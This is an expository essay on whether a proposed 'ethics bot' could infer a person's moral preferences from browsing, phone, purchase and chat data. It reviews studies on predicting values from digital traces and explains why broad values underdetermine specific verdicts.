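# Whether an ethics bot can infer a person's moral preferences from personal data

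## What an ethics bot is and what it would have to infer

An ethics bot is a proposed computer program that would infer a person's moral preferences from data about that person and then instruct the person's devices to follow them. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed the idea in 2016, when driverless cars and "smart" household machines had begun to make small decisions without human input. Some of those decisions are moral ones, such as whether a car stops for a hitchhiker, or whether shopping software buys the cheapest shirt or one from a factory with decent conditions. The Etzionis wanted such machines to act as their owners would think right, but doubted that owners would ever write out the instructions, so their bot would infer them from records that owners leave behind anyway. Before deciding whether such a bot is desirable, we need to know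 whether those records are detailed, plentiful, representative and consistent enough to support the inference.

### The proposal

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, define the bot as a program that analyses "many thousands of items of information" about a person's acts to determine that person's moral preferences. Some of this information is public on the internet, and some comes from the person's own computer and devices. Etzioni and Etzioni compare the bot to the software advertisers use to work out what a consumer is likely to buy, except that the bot's results are used to serve the person they describe.

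The main example is someone who buys recycled paper, drives a Prius (a hybrid car), gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot would infer from these facts that the person values environmental protection highly. It would then instruct the person's car to take only environmentally friendly fuel, to run the air conditioning only when the temperature is high, and to turn off the engine at stops. The bot therefore assesses the person's preferences and imposes them on devices, without giving the car an ethical theory to reason with.

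A moral profile, the bot's stored description of what the person prefers on moral grounds, links the two functions. The example covers this step only briefly. Five facts are reduced to one phrase about environmental protection, and three orders are drawn from it. But the phrase alone doesn't determine the orders, because it doesn't specify whether the air conditioning should come on at 25 degrees or 32, or whether that should change with an elderly parent in the back seat. In the example, the Etzionis supply those details.

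In a second illustration from 2016, the bot infers that a person's moral preference is to maximise self-interest, and applies this to both their shopping and their finances. The person's devices would shop for low prices and good quality, regardless of any charges the sellers had faced over unsafe workplaces, low pay or pollution. The person's financial software would give to charity only when tax deductions or goodwill made up for the gift.

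The Etzionis also describe the Nest thermostat, which more than a million people already use, as "a very simple ethics bot" because it assesses preferences and applies them to the heating. For a week it records how warm or cool a household likes its rooms. It then uses a motion sensor to save energy when nobody is home and to restore the preferred temperature when somebody is.

That classification is generous. A household that keeps its rooms at 17 degrees may be worried about carbon emissions, short of money, or happy to wear thick jumpers. The thermostat works equally well in all three cases because it only has to repeat one kind of decision on one device. A program that used the same week of readings to choose fuel for the household's car would have to infer which reason applied. Although Nest is good evidence that software can learn and reproduce a habit, it provides almost no evidence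 that software can learn a value and apply it to other kinds of decisions.

### Why not ask the community, or the owner?

The Etzionis proposed the ethics bot after rejecting alternatives, one of which was to program machines with the values of the community. They objected that people belong to several communities at once, and that agreement within a community tends to be abstract. For example, many people think the environment should be protected but disagree about emission limits, or about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. Opinion polls do not settle which values to use, because their results depend on the wording and order of the questions and on who asks them. People even give different answers when the same pollster asks them the same question again.

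This argument also raises a problem for their own proposal, because a person's abstract values, like a community's, don't specify what to do in a particular case. A programmer who knows that most Americans value the environment cannot tell whether the car should idle, and knowing that one particular American values it is not obviously more helpful. Repeated polls may also vary partly because the respondents' own preferences do, in which case their records will vary too.

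The other alternative was to let owners choose from a menu of settings, as Tesla does with the distance a car keeps from the one in front. Etzioni and Etzioni doubt that this approach can be extended much further. They cite studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default setting, even when the choice was a plain yes or no. Facebook users had already complained that five main privacy settings were too complex, and a Google representative had talked of offering up to a hundred. An owner with a car, a fridge, a bank app and a thermostat would face a menu like this for each, and would soon tire of them.

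People also cope with complicated choices by ignoring most of the relevant information. A car buyer compares only price, mileage and colour. A donor considers a charity's cause, where it works and its reputation for honesty, but doesn't check its ratio of expenses to payouts or whether its leadership recently changed. Economists call preferences lexicographic when a person decides on the most important attribute alone. Software has no such limits, so the Etzionis expected a bot to reflect all of a person's moral preferences rather than only the few that come to mind.

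If a donor chose charities on three attributes and never considered overheads, the donation record carries information only about those three attributes. The bot would have to learn from another source how much weight the donor would give to overheads.

### The limits the Etzionis set

The bot would govern only choices that the law leaves open. If an owner habitually speeds through school zones, the bot does not pass the habit on to the car, because society has already decided the matter for everyone. Some decisions involve both the law and the bot. The law requires a car to yield to pedestrians in many circumstances, while the bot could determine whether the car stays close to the legal limit or gives people more room. Neither the law nor the bot covers the rare crash in which somebody must be harmed. Etzioni and Etzioni remark that a car would need to follow a person for "several lifetimes"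 to learn ethics from such events. They would leave the choice of victim to chance and compensate through no-fault insurance.

Owners could override the bot at any point, and the bot would update its profile at regular intervals. The Etzionis described ethics bots as "a research agenda" and noted that programs for recommending films and books were also still works in progress, but they argued that even a weak bot would be better than none.

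Leaving the law out lowers the stakes but does not make the inference easier, because following the law never required inferring the owner's views. Software can keep a car under the speed limit without any information about its owner. The bot is left with conduct on which people may legitimately differ, where the individual's own views are the only guide.

### What the proposal assumes

An ethics bot can work only if a person's conduct reveals their moral preferences. The Etzionis thought conduct was a better guide than interviews or questionnaires because what people profess correlates poorly with what they do. For example, a man may claim to attend church regularly while his records show that he was on the golf course during services.

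Yet in two uses they proposed for the bot, a person's record conflicts with his moral view. In one, he asks the bot for an honest assessment of himself, discovers that he gave less to charity over ten years than he had believed, and tells his financial software to give more. In the other, he has the bot mute his car's horn in advance, in case he later has a fit of road rage. In both cases the owner gives the corrective instruction himself. A bot that simply followed the record would have kept his donations low and left the horn on.

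The proposal also assumes that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits, so that one bot can serve for shopping, driving and volunteering. A person may leave thousands of purchase records but hardly any record of moral choices made while driving. If the same values guide both, the bot can use the purchases to infer the person's moral preferences about driving. Otherwise, it needs separate evidence for each part of life.

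The Etzionis also expected the bots' approximations of a person's moral preferences to improve with the technology. They saw no logical reason why such bots could not exist, and thought the best test was to invest in building some. That is reasonable, but better software can only extract information that the data contain. If two people hold opposite views about idling engines but leave identical records, no algorithm can use those records to tell them apart.

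### Values, preferences, judgements and conduct

The phrase "moral preferences" covers different things, and an example in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) helps to separate them. Flora is at a restaurant with friends who have been arguing about climate change and animal welfare. She can order locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon, or vegan quinoa.

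Her moral values are broad concerns, such as caring about animals and the environment. A moral preference is a ranking of options on moral grounds, apart from taste, habit or cost, so she may rank the quinoa above the beef even if the beef sounds tastier to her. A moral judgement is a verdict on a particular act, such as that it would be wrong for her to order the beef today. Her behaviour is what she orders.

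Suppose the bill shows roast beef. Flora may have thought that eating beef was wrong but given in to temptation. She may have chosen it on principle, mistakenly believing that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. She may be unsure about something deeper, such as whether ecosystems matter in themselves or only for what they provide. Or she may see nothing wrong with beef. The bill fits all four explanations, so an ethics bot couldn't tell from it alone which is right. O'Neill and colleagues treat the first three as different ways a person might want to improve, and each calls for a different kind of help.

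Flora later visits her grandmother, who has lovingly prepared a chicken dish. Eating it may well be right by Flora's own values, because refusing would hurt someone she loves. A profile that held only "cares about animals" would be accurate, but it would yield the wrong verdict here.

### Granularity and quantity

Data about a person can be inadequate in two separate ways. The granularity problem is that the data may support only broad descriptions of the person's values, while the bot has to judge specific cases. The quantity problem is that one person's data may contain too few informative choices to fit a reliable model of that person. A recorded choice is informative if the person would probably have chosen differently had they held different moral views.

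A large log can contain almost no choices that reveal a person's moral preferences. A thermostat that records its setting every minute produces 525,600 readings a year. If nobody touches the dial, the readings are all the same, and the setting could reflect a wish to save money, a moral principle or a habit of wearing warm clothes indoors.

Privacy, which the Etzionis thought was one of the easier domains, shows that the granularity problem can arise even with plenty of data. They wrote that most people are privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists who will share information if they get enough in return, or unconcerned. Fundamentalists reveal themselves by using multiple email addresses and changing their passwords often. Years of such records might establish beyond doubt that a woman is a fundamentalist, but they would not show whether her phone should share her location with her sister during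 a storm.

A detailed source, however, can be very short. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later project for personal software that would preserve its user's "soft ethics", meaning what a person ought to do over and above existing regulation. The project starts from a questionnaire of thirteen scenarios. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down as the respondent is leaving, and a clerk starts writing out numbered cards by hand. The respondent answers yes or no to stopping to help, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four considerations weighed: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, personal experience, and respect for the law. That allows 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250 different replies to a single scenario. The whole questionnaire takes 65 answers, and the ratings give some indication of the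 person's reasons, which the thermostat log does not.

However, detail about thirteen scenarios does not by itself cover a fourteenth. To cover new situations, Donati and colleagues sort scenarios by which of the four considerations each one puts under pressure. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible categories, and a preference from one scenario is meant to apply to every other scenario in its category. Thirteen scenarios leave at least three categories empty. The categories are also broad. One that puts only consequences for others under pressure might include both the post-office queue and the question of whether to tell a stranger that her partner is deceiving her, and many people would step in at the post office but say nothing to the stranger.

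The method would also discard replies in which the answer and the justification don't fit together, such as when a respondent helps the clerk but gives consequences for others a rating of 1. So far, the check for this exists only in outline. One of the scenarios is also odd, because it asks whether the respondent would walk through an open gate and steal ripe fruit from a private park, which is hardly a choice the law leaves open.

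Reducing one problem tends to make the other worse. A single score for environmental concern can be inferred from a few informative choices, but giving separate weights to fuel, cooling, idling, diet and flights requires evidence about each one, and even more evidence if the weights depend on who is in the car.

### Other ways to acquire a person's values

The Etzionis' method is one of five that O'Neill and colleagues list for systems meant to give personal moral assistance:

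- The user completes surveys about priorities, about which considerations matter, or about particular scenarios.
- The system puts specific questions to the user to fill gaps in its model.
- The system infers values from the user's own choices and behaviour, as an ethics bot would.
- The system combines the user's behaviour with other people's and relies on correlations across the population, a form of pooling.
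- The user gives feedback on the system's judgements and recommendations.

Surveys and gap-filling questions are forms of elicitation, in which people know that they are stating a moral view. An ethics bot is appealing mainly because it requires nothing from its owner, but this also makes its task difficult, because people don't produce behavioural traces in order to express a moral position. A designer could combine several of the methods. In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues called such efforts very rudimentary and knew of no system that let users personalise recommendations by their moral values in a fine-grained way. Automated investment advisers could exclude weapons or tobacco companies, but this is a coarse filter.

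They also worry about who else would want the results. A landlord might want to know how much a prospective tenant respects property rights, and an employer or a divorce lawyer would want to know other things. The Etzionis had replied to privacy concerns by pointing out that commercial data brokers already hold as many as 1,500 items on a person. But a moral profile is a new inference from those items. Any progress on the granularity problem would let it predict a person's verdicts more precisely, which would make it more sensitive and increase what the landlord would pay for it.

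Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose a related device that takes moral criteria from its user, whereas an ethics bot would have to infer the user's values. Their artificial moral advisor gathers facts and recommends the option that best meets the criteria. For someone who wants an empty cup recycled, the advisor would find out what the cup is made of and whether the waste from a particular bin ever reaches a recycling plant. A panel of moral experts would fit the advisor with basic filters, for instance against advising anyone to kill or steal. The Etzionis leave such limits to the law.

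The moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose leaves decisions to the user, who can reject mistaken advice. They even welcome some counterintuitive advice, because it may prompt users to re-examine their principles. An ethics bot sends its instructions to a machine instead. If it has a car take on a different fuel without telling the owner, the owner has no prompt to reconsider.

The advisor still relies on some inference. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that many people have no moral theory to enter as a setting. The software might therefore ask these users what they consider appropriate in various circumstances and derive a set of rules from their answers. If a user cared about animal welfare when choosing one restaurant, it might record that and apply the principle to later choices. It too would then be generalising from a few answers to cases it had not asked the user about.

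Published criticism of the Etzionis over the problem of data is hard to find. The closest is *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), in which Liu, Moore and colleagues object that Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed advisor assumes each user has one stable set of values. On their reading of moral psychology, people construct their preferences as the situation requires and weigh the same considerations differently in different contexts. They regard this flexibility as useful, and perhaps necessary, rather than a fault for software to correct. Users could revise their settings, but they might not notice when their views had shifted.

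Only part of this carries over to the ethics bot. Regular updates from new records could catch a gradual change of mind that a person would never think to report. Variation between contexts is harder to handle, because the bot would need informative choices from each kind of situation to learn how its owner weighs considerations there.

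## What browsing and phone records have been shown to reveal about values

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours*, tested whether a month of web browsing or smartphone use is enough to predict a person's moral outlook. They paid 7,633 people in the United States for access to their records, had them complete questionnaires about their morals, values and circumstances, and checked the predictions against their answers. The study comes close to a direct test of the Etzionis' idea because an ethics bot would collect much the same records from its owner's devices, though the researchers did not aim to build one.

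The sample is more representative than most in this field, which tends to rely on the users of a single website, but it still underrepresents young adults and Hispanic people. Only 3.4% of participants were aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% of the population, and 4.5% were Hispanic, compared with 17.8%.

### How a log becomes a prediction

About two thirds of the participants (5,008) shared their desktop browsing. The other 2,625 installed an app that logged which websites they opened in the phone's browser and which apps were on screen. To protect privacy, the researchers stored only the domain name of each site, so they could see that someone had spent ten minutes on wikipedia.org but not which articles they had read. They also excluded anyone who had visited fewer than 30 domains, because predictions for such people were erratic.

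The data were arranged in a table with one row for each remaining participant and one column for each domain or app that anyone in the study had used. Each cell held the number of times the participant had used that domain or app, so most cells were empty. The table did not record the options a person turned down. If a woman spent an evening deciding between two charities and gave to one of them, the table would show only a few visits to each charity's website.

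Kalimeri and colleagues then trained a separate random forest for each trait. A random forest is a standard machine learning method made up of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions about their counts, such as whether they opened a Bible app more than twice. The forest combines the trees' answers into a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the person is to score high on the trait.

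To test the random forests, the researchers divided participants into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Each forest was therefore tested only on people whose questionnaires had not been used to train it.

This procedure relies entirely on pooling data across people. The forest learns from thousands of other people that users of some app tend to score high on some trait, and predicts that a newcomer who uses the app will too. It doesn't identify what one person's choices have in common, as the Etzionis described when they inferred environmental values from recycled paper and a Prius.

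### What the models had to predict

One set of targets came from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It describes people's moral outlooks by how much weight they give to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its questionnaire has 30 items, six for each concern.

The other set came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which are broad goals that guide people across situations. Kalimeri and colleagues used a version with ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Not all of these values are moral. For example, a high score on stimulation means that someone likes novelty, and a bot can't infer their views on right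 and wrong from that.

For both questionnaires, the researchers split participants at the median and labelled them "high" or "low" on each trait. This makes the statistics easier but discards most of the detail. Two people just either side of the median get opposite labels, while someone just above it gets the same label as the highest scorer. With five foundations and two labels each, even a flawless model could distinguish only 32 moral profiles.

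### The scores

The study's measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high scorer above a randomly chosen low scorer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At 0.65, the model puts 65 out of 100 such pairs in the right order.

| Target | Desktop browsing | Best result from phone records |
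|---|---|---|
| **Moral foundations** | | |
| Authority | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Purity | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| **Basic values** | | |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Benevolence | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Conformity | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Hedonism | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Power | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Security | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stimulation | 0.56 | 0.58 |
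| Tradition | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Universalism | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| **Demographics** | | |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Age (six groups) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Income (eight bands) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The phone column shows the best of three attempts (browsing, apps, and both together), so it makes the predictions look slightly better than they are. Some of these scores also varied a good deal between the five groups, such as the 0.62 for universalism, which has a standard deviation of 0.06.

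When each model chose between two classes, a month of browsing and phone records predicted a person's gender, age, income or party better than any of the five moral foundations. Income had first seemed as hard to predict as morality because the income model chose among eight bands, while the moral models chose between two labels. When Kalimeri and colleagues reduced income to two classes, its score rose to 0.70. The score for age rose to 0.86 when the model predicted only which side of 49 a person was on, and the score for telling Democrats from Republicans was 0.70.

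The trait closest to the Etzionis' own example is universalism, which covers concern for nature and for the welfare of all people. The phone apps and websites that contributed most to predicting it had little to do with either. People who used the Fox News, Facebook, Instagram and eBay apps tended to score lower. Using the Twitter app also predicted low universalism, while visiting twitter.com predicted high universalism. Since it's hard to think of a moral difference between opening Twitter in an app and in a browser, the random forest's predictions probably reflected how different sorts of people use their phones, or just noise.

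### What such a score means for one person

Psychologists usually report this kind of accuracy as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when predictions and real scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. A correlation of 0.3 counts as respectable in personality research. To see what it is worth to an individual, suppose that predictions and real scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both are bell-shaped and one rises in a straight line with the other. Then among the people a model places above the median, the share who really are above it is

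½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If predicted and actual scores correlate at *r* = 0.3, the prediction places a person on the correct side of the median about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even if a person's predicted score is higher than 95% of other people's predicted scores, the chance that her actual score is above the median is only about 70%.

AUROC can be converted to a correlation under the same assumptions. For traits split at the median, AUROC = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2), so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. The best moral score in the table, 0.67 for purity, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, and about 62% of the people the model classed as high on purity would actually be high. The fairness score, 0.58, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 and an accuracy of about 56%, so a bot that classed a thousand owners as caring more than most about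 fairness would misclassify about 440 of them.

A moral profile also has to be right about several traits at once. If errors on the five foundations were independent, the best models in the table would place about 7 in 100 people on the correct side of all five medians, compared with 3 in 100 by guessing. Both real figures would be somewhat higher, because people who score high on authority often score high on loyalty and purity too.

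Some of the error comes from the questionnaires, since six items measure a person's concern for fairness only roughly. But the items were fairly consistent (a reliability of 0.74 for fairness), and the usual correction for measurement error would raise the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.21.

### Would more data help?

Advertisers and phone companies hold years of records, so it matters whether these scores were low only because the data covered just a month. For gender, models did better when Kalimeri and colleagues trained them on people who had visited many sites, with AUROC rising from about 0.7 to 0.8. They then took the 1,210 people who had each visited at least 200 domains and gave the models a growing list of each person's most visited sites. Scores for moral foundations, values and demographics changed little once the list was longer than about 40 sites.

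The researchers still expected longer observation to help. They suggest that people express moral views on particular occasions that everyday browsing may not capture, and that a longer record would contain more of those occasions. This seems a good reason to keep observing people until they make informative choices, but not to collect another 160 websites from the same month, which the researchers' own analysis suggests wouldn't help.

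The study had no data on purchases, donations or messages, and it lacked the full web addresses that would have shown what people were reading. The Etzionis' bot would have all of these, so it might learn more than the table suggests. The table does show that the records that are easiest to collect, which any internet provider already has, are weak evidence about morals.

### Likes, posts and chat histories

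The best-known precedent used Facebook Likes, which are closer to public statements of approval than website visits are. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and openness, from people's Likes. Kalimeri and colleagues give the 2013 study's correlations as 0.29 to 0.43, which by the formula above means correctly placing a person above or below the median 59% to 64% of the time. As in the later study, demographics were easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.93 for gender and 0.85 for political party.

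Values were harder to predict than personality. Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tried to predict Schwartz's values from Likes in 2015, but the scores were low and appeared only in the paper's supplement. In 2014, Chen and colleagues predicted groups of Schwartz values from the words people wrote on social media, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.61. These were about the same as the results of the browsing study, which used no text.

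*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on inferring young people's mental health from their social media conversations, points out that large language models work directly on raw text, whereas earlier methods needed word lists or hand-built measures of behaviour. The correlations for personality have hardly changed, though. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with people's own reports. Piastra and Catellani got roughly 0.25 to 0.40 with ChatGPT-4, and the model's confidence in its answers was a poor guide to their accuracy. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this without training on people whose scores were known, and both are now old models.

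In the closest recent test for values, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people chatted with an AI companion for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. The companion's instructions did not mention values, so the conversations covered dinner plans, video games and worries about work. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on that person's behalf. On average, it chose the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Overall, the value scores it produced had a correlation of about 0.58 with people's own scores.

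That is much larger than 0.3, but it may not measure the same thing. Most people rate kindness to friends above power over others, so a model that gave everybody the same sensible answers would do fairly well without using any information about the individual. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* points out that predictions can match people's reports overall and still fail to preserve the differences between people.

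Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and penalises large misses most heavily. Kappa was only 0.24 for being a dependable member of one's group, even though the model was within a point 79% of the time. It was 0.26 for protecting nature and 0.12 for following rules. The highest of the 19 values was humility, at 0.48. These estimates are rough because the study had only twenty people, but they look much less impressive than the 0.58.

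Many of the model's mistakes came from treating a topic's absence from the data as evidence that the person didn't value it. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Its explanation was fluent enough that he began to doubt his own answer. Another man rated caring for nature 6 and also got a 2. The model gave a third participant too low a score for wanting wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. A newer model would probably not use the kebab as evidence, but it would still have no conversations about nature from which to infer the second man's rating.

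In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a language model rate the values people expressed in their real message histories, and allowed it to answer "no data" instead of guessing. In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.

Koo and colleagues' main finding, that the values people express vary with whom they are talking to, creates a different difficulty for a bot. They collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and built a separate value profile for each relationship. They then had a classifier match held-back conversations to the right relationship using only the value ratings. Its odds of being right were twice those of guessing. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right about 40% of the time instead of 25%. The differences also tended to agree with what participants had said about their relationships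 before seeing any results. The effect is modest, but it implies that a profile built from a woman's work messages will differ somewhat from one built from her messages to her mother. Koo and colleagues don't treat either profile as more authentic, but a bot would have to decide which values to act on.

Accuracy has clearly improved on another task that is easy to confuse with this one, detecting which moral foundations appear in a piece of text. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model to do this and report AUROCs of 0.87 on tweets and 0.91 on Reddit comments. But the model is scored against human annotators' labels for the text, which don't measure the writer's values. For example, an angry post about a mistreated dog plainly involves care, but most people would be angry about the dog, including many who score below the median on care.

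Even the value labels are open to dispute. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a project that used a trained model to build value profiles for 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, about 600 per user. *Whose Values?* objects that this line of work assumes every text has one correct value label, although readers can reasonably disagree about which values a comment expresses. Collecting more comments would not settle that disagreement.

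### Moral views, or the groups people belong to?

Older people, religious people and Republicans say different things about authority and tradition, on average, than younger people, secular people and Democrats. A model could therefore predict a person's views better than chance by roughly inferring which groups they belong to and assigning the views typical of those groups. This hardly matters for an advertiser, but it matters a lot for an ethics bot. The bot would then be applying a community's values, which is the approach the Etzionis rejected, and it would be wrong about people who disagree with their group.

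To check whether browsing records reveal something about the individual, a researcher could fit one model on age, gender, ethnicity, education and party alone, and another with the records added. Only the second model's improvement over the first would count as evidence. The main text of the study by Kalimeri and colleagues compares desktop with phone records, and browsing with apps, but doesn't include this baseline, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 0.66 score for authority would remain after accounting for those five traits.

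The lists of best predictors give some reason to suspect that the model infers people's values from their age, family status or politics. Using Snapchat was among the strongest signs that a participant was aged 18 to 24 and had no children. It was also the strongest sign of low "conservation", the group of values made up of security, conformity and tradition. Visits to the science site iflscience.com helped to identify Democrats and also pointed to low scores on authority, purity, conformity and tradition. The model would probably assign a 20-year-old Snapchat user with traditional views on duty much the same values as other 20-year-olds.

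Other predictors look more like moral conduct. Visits to the petition site change.org predicted high care and high fairness, and visits to an animal rescue charity's site predicted high care. Neither site was among the ten best predictors of any demographic trait. The Etzionis had this kind of record in mind, and signing petitions for strangers arguably reveals something about a person that her age does not. Still, these predictors come from the models that combined phone browsing with apps, which scored 0.55 on care and fairness.

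## From broad values to verdicts on particular cases

Browsing and phone records predict people's values only weakly. Even if better records gave an ethics bot accurate scores for its owner on care, fairness, concern for nature and other values, the bot would still have to decide what her car should do at a red light, and a high score for concern about nature doesn't specify that.

### The steps between a value and a verdict

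To guide a machine, a value such as "cares about the environment" first has to become a principle about specific acts, such as "don't burn fuel for nothing". The principle then needs exceptions, because few people would apply it on a freezing night with a baby in the car. A verdict also depends on the facts of the case, such as how long the car will be stopped.

In the Etzionis' example, the bot goes from recycled paper, a Prius and a few other facts to a car that turns off its engine at stops. That conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

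- She bought the paper for environmental reasons, and not because the shop stocked no other kind.
- Her concern extends to exhaust fumes as well as to forests and rubbish.
- Turning off the engine at this particular stop would reduce emissions.
- She thinks the reduction is worth a slower start and a cabin that cools down.
- Nothing about this journey is an exception for her.
- She wants the car to act on the principle every time, instead of leaving it to her to act on when she feels like it.

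The purchases give some support to the first premise, and the Prius gives some to the second. The bot could look up the third, which is a fact about engines. The other three are about the owner, and nothing on the Etzionis' list bears on them, so a programmer would have to guess. In a 2016 version of the example, the Etzionis had the bot tell the car "to idle the engine at stops", presumably by mistake. A reader who knows about engines can spot the mistake, but the owner's shopping would not reveal it.

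The philosopher Michael Klenk raises the same difficulty by asking whether vegetarianism means meat-free meals or meat-free restaurants. A bot that books tables for a vegetarian has to choose one reading. Ten years of grocery receipts without any meat would show that she is a vegetarian, but they would look the same under either reading. Restaurant bills would help more. If she often eats at steakhouses, she evidently doesn't insist on meat-free restaurants. But if she eats only at vegetarian ones, she may object to the others or may just like having more than one dish to choose from.

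If the bot has other jobs, it may also have to decide whether to order tinned meat for her cat or sausages for a guest. Another thousand meat-free dinners would make it more certain of the label but wouldn't settle either question.

### What detail costs

Economists have a standard model for choices of this kind, which makes it possible to count what a detailed profile would have to contain. The model describes each option by a list of features, *x*, and describes the person by a list of weights, *w*, one for each feature. To compare options A and B, it takes the difference between them on each feature, multiplies it by the person's weight for that feature, and adds up the results. A logistic function then turns the total into a probability:

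P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(*x*A − *x*B)))

A total of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the total rises.

Suppose a car can take a route that cuts carbon dioxide emissions by one kilogram but adds five minutes to the trip. For its owner, each kilogram saved has a weight of 1 and each minute lost has a weight of −0.1. The total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model gives a 62% chance that she would choose the cleaner route. With a ten-minute delay the total is zero, and with a longer delay she would usually prefer the faster route.

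Her neighbour gives each kilogram a weight of only 0.3 and gives time the same weight as she does. He breaks even at three minutes and has a 45% chance of choosing the five-minute detour. Both care about the environment, in the sense that their weights on emissions are positive, but they disagree about every detour between three and ten minutes that saves a kilogram. If we know only that someone holds a value, we know the sign of its weight but not its size relative to the other weights, on which the verdict depends.

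This simple version also assumes that a feature matters equally in all circumstances, so that a minute's delay counts the same with a sick child in the car as without one. To allow for exceptions, the model needs interactions, which are extra weights that apply only when two features occur together. "No meat, unless refusing would hurt the host" is an interaction between what is in the dish and who cooked it. The numbers grow quickly, even when every feature is a plain yes or no:

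| Yes-or-no features | Weights | Pairwise interactions | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

With ten features, a profile that allows for every pairwise exception contains 55 numbers. Exceptions that depend on three features at once would add 120. A profile with every possible interaction would contain 1,023 numbers, one fewer than the number of cases because only differences between scores matter. This amounts to storing a separate score for each case, so the profile could represent any set of moral views about the ten features, but it couldn't predict the person's view of a case she hadn't already judged.

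A bot can therefore generalise only if its designer leaves interactions out, and each omission assumes that the owner makes no exception for that combination. The ten-weight model covers all 1,024 cases by assuming that she makes no exceptions. The bot must also estimate each remaining number from choices she has made, and she may not have made enough of them.

The designer also chooses the features. If "the host would be hurt" isn't among them, the bot will treat Flora's chicken dinner at her grandmother's house like any other chicken dinner, no matter how many of her meals it has on record.

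### Three types of privacy preference

The Etzionis expected privacy to be one of the easier domains because people fall into three types: fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. If a person's type predicted what they want in particular cases, a bot that knew only their type could manage their phone's privacy settings without any of the weights above.

The types come from Alan Westin, a privacy researcher who ran more than thirty surveys between 1978 and 2004. *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, 2014) describes how his index works. Respondents rate how far they agree that consumers have lost all control over their personal information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws and practices protect it reasonably well. Anyone who gives a worried answer to all three questions is a fundamentalist, anyone who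 gives none is unconcerned, and everybody else is a pragmatist. Each question has four possible answers, so 48 of the 64 possible combinations classify a person as a pragmatist.

None of the questions covers what the respondent would share or with whom. A man who thinks companies are careless with data may still give them his for a discount, and a woman who trusts companies may not want her boss to know where she spends her weekends.

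Woodruff and colleagues tested the types on 884 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants answered Westin's questions, and at least a week later each read three scenarios drawn at random from a set of twenty. In one, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in return for the rights to all of a person's medical records, present and future. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to accept.

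The three types did not differ significantly in their answers to any of the twenty scenarios. A person's type accounted for 2% of the variation in answers on average, and 7% at most. About 128 people answered each scenario, and splitting that many people into three random groups would account for about 1.6% by chance.

Woodruff and colleagues also considered whether the types might differ over the consequences of sharing, even if they agreed about sharing itself. They told participants what would result from each decision, for example that the medical records would help cure a disease that nobody in the participant's family had. Across 74 such outcomes, they again found no significant differences between the types after correcting for the number of tests. Grouping people differently by their answers to Westin's questions didn't predict the responses significantly better. Personality and demographics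 were at best slightly better predictors than the types.

The types were modestly related to other broad measures, though, including the purity, loyalty and authority scores from moral foundations theory. A designer who checked a privacy profile only against other questionnaires might therefore be encouraged, and would discover the problem only by asking people about particular decisions.

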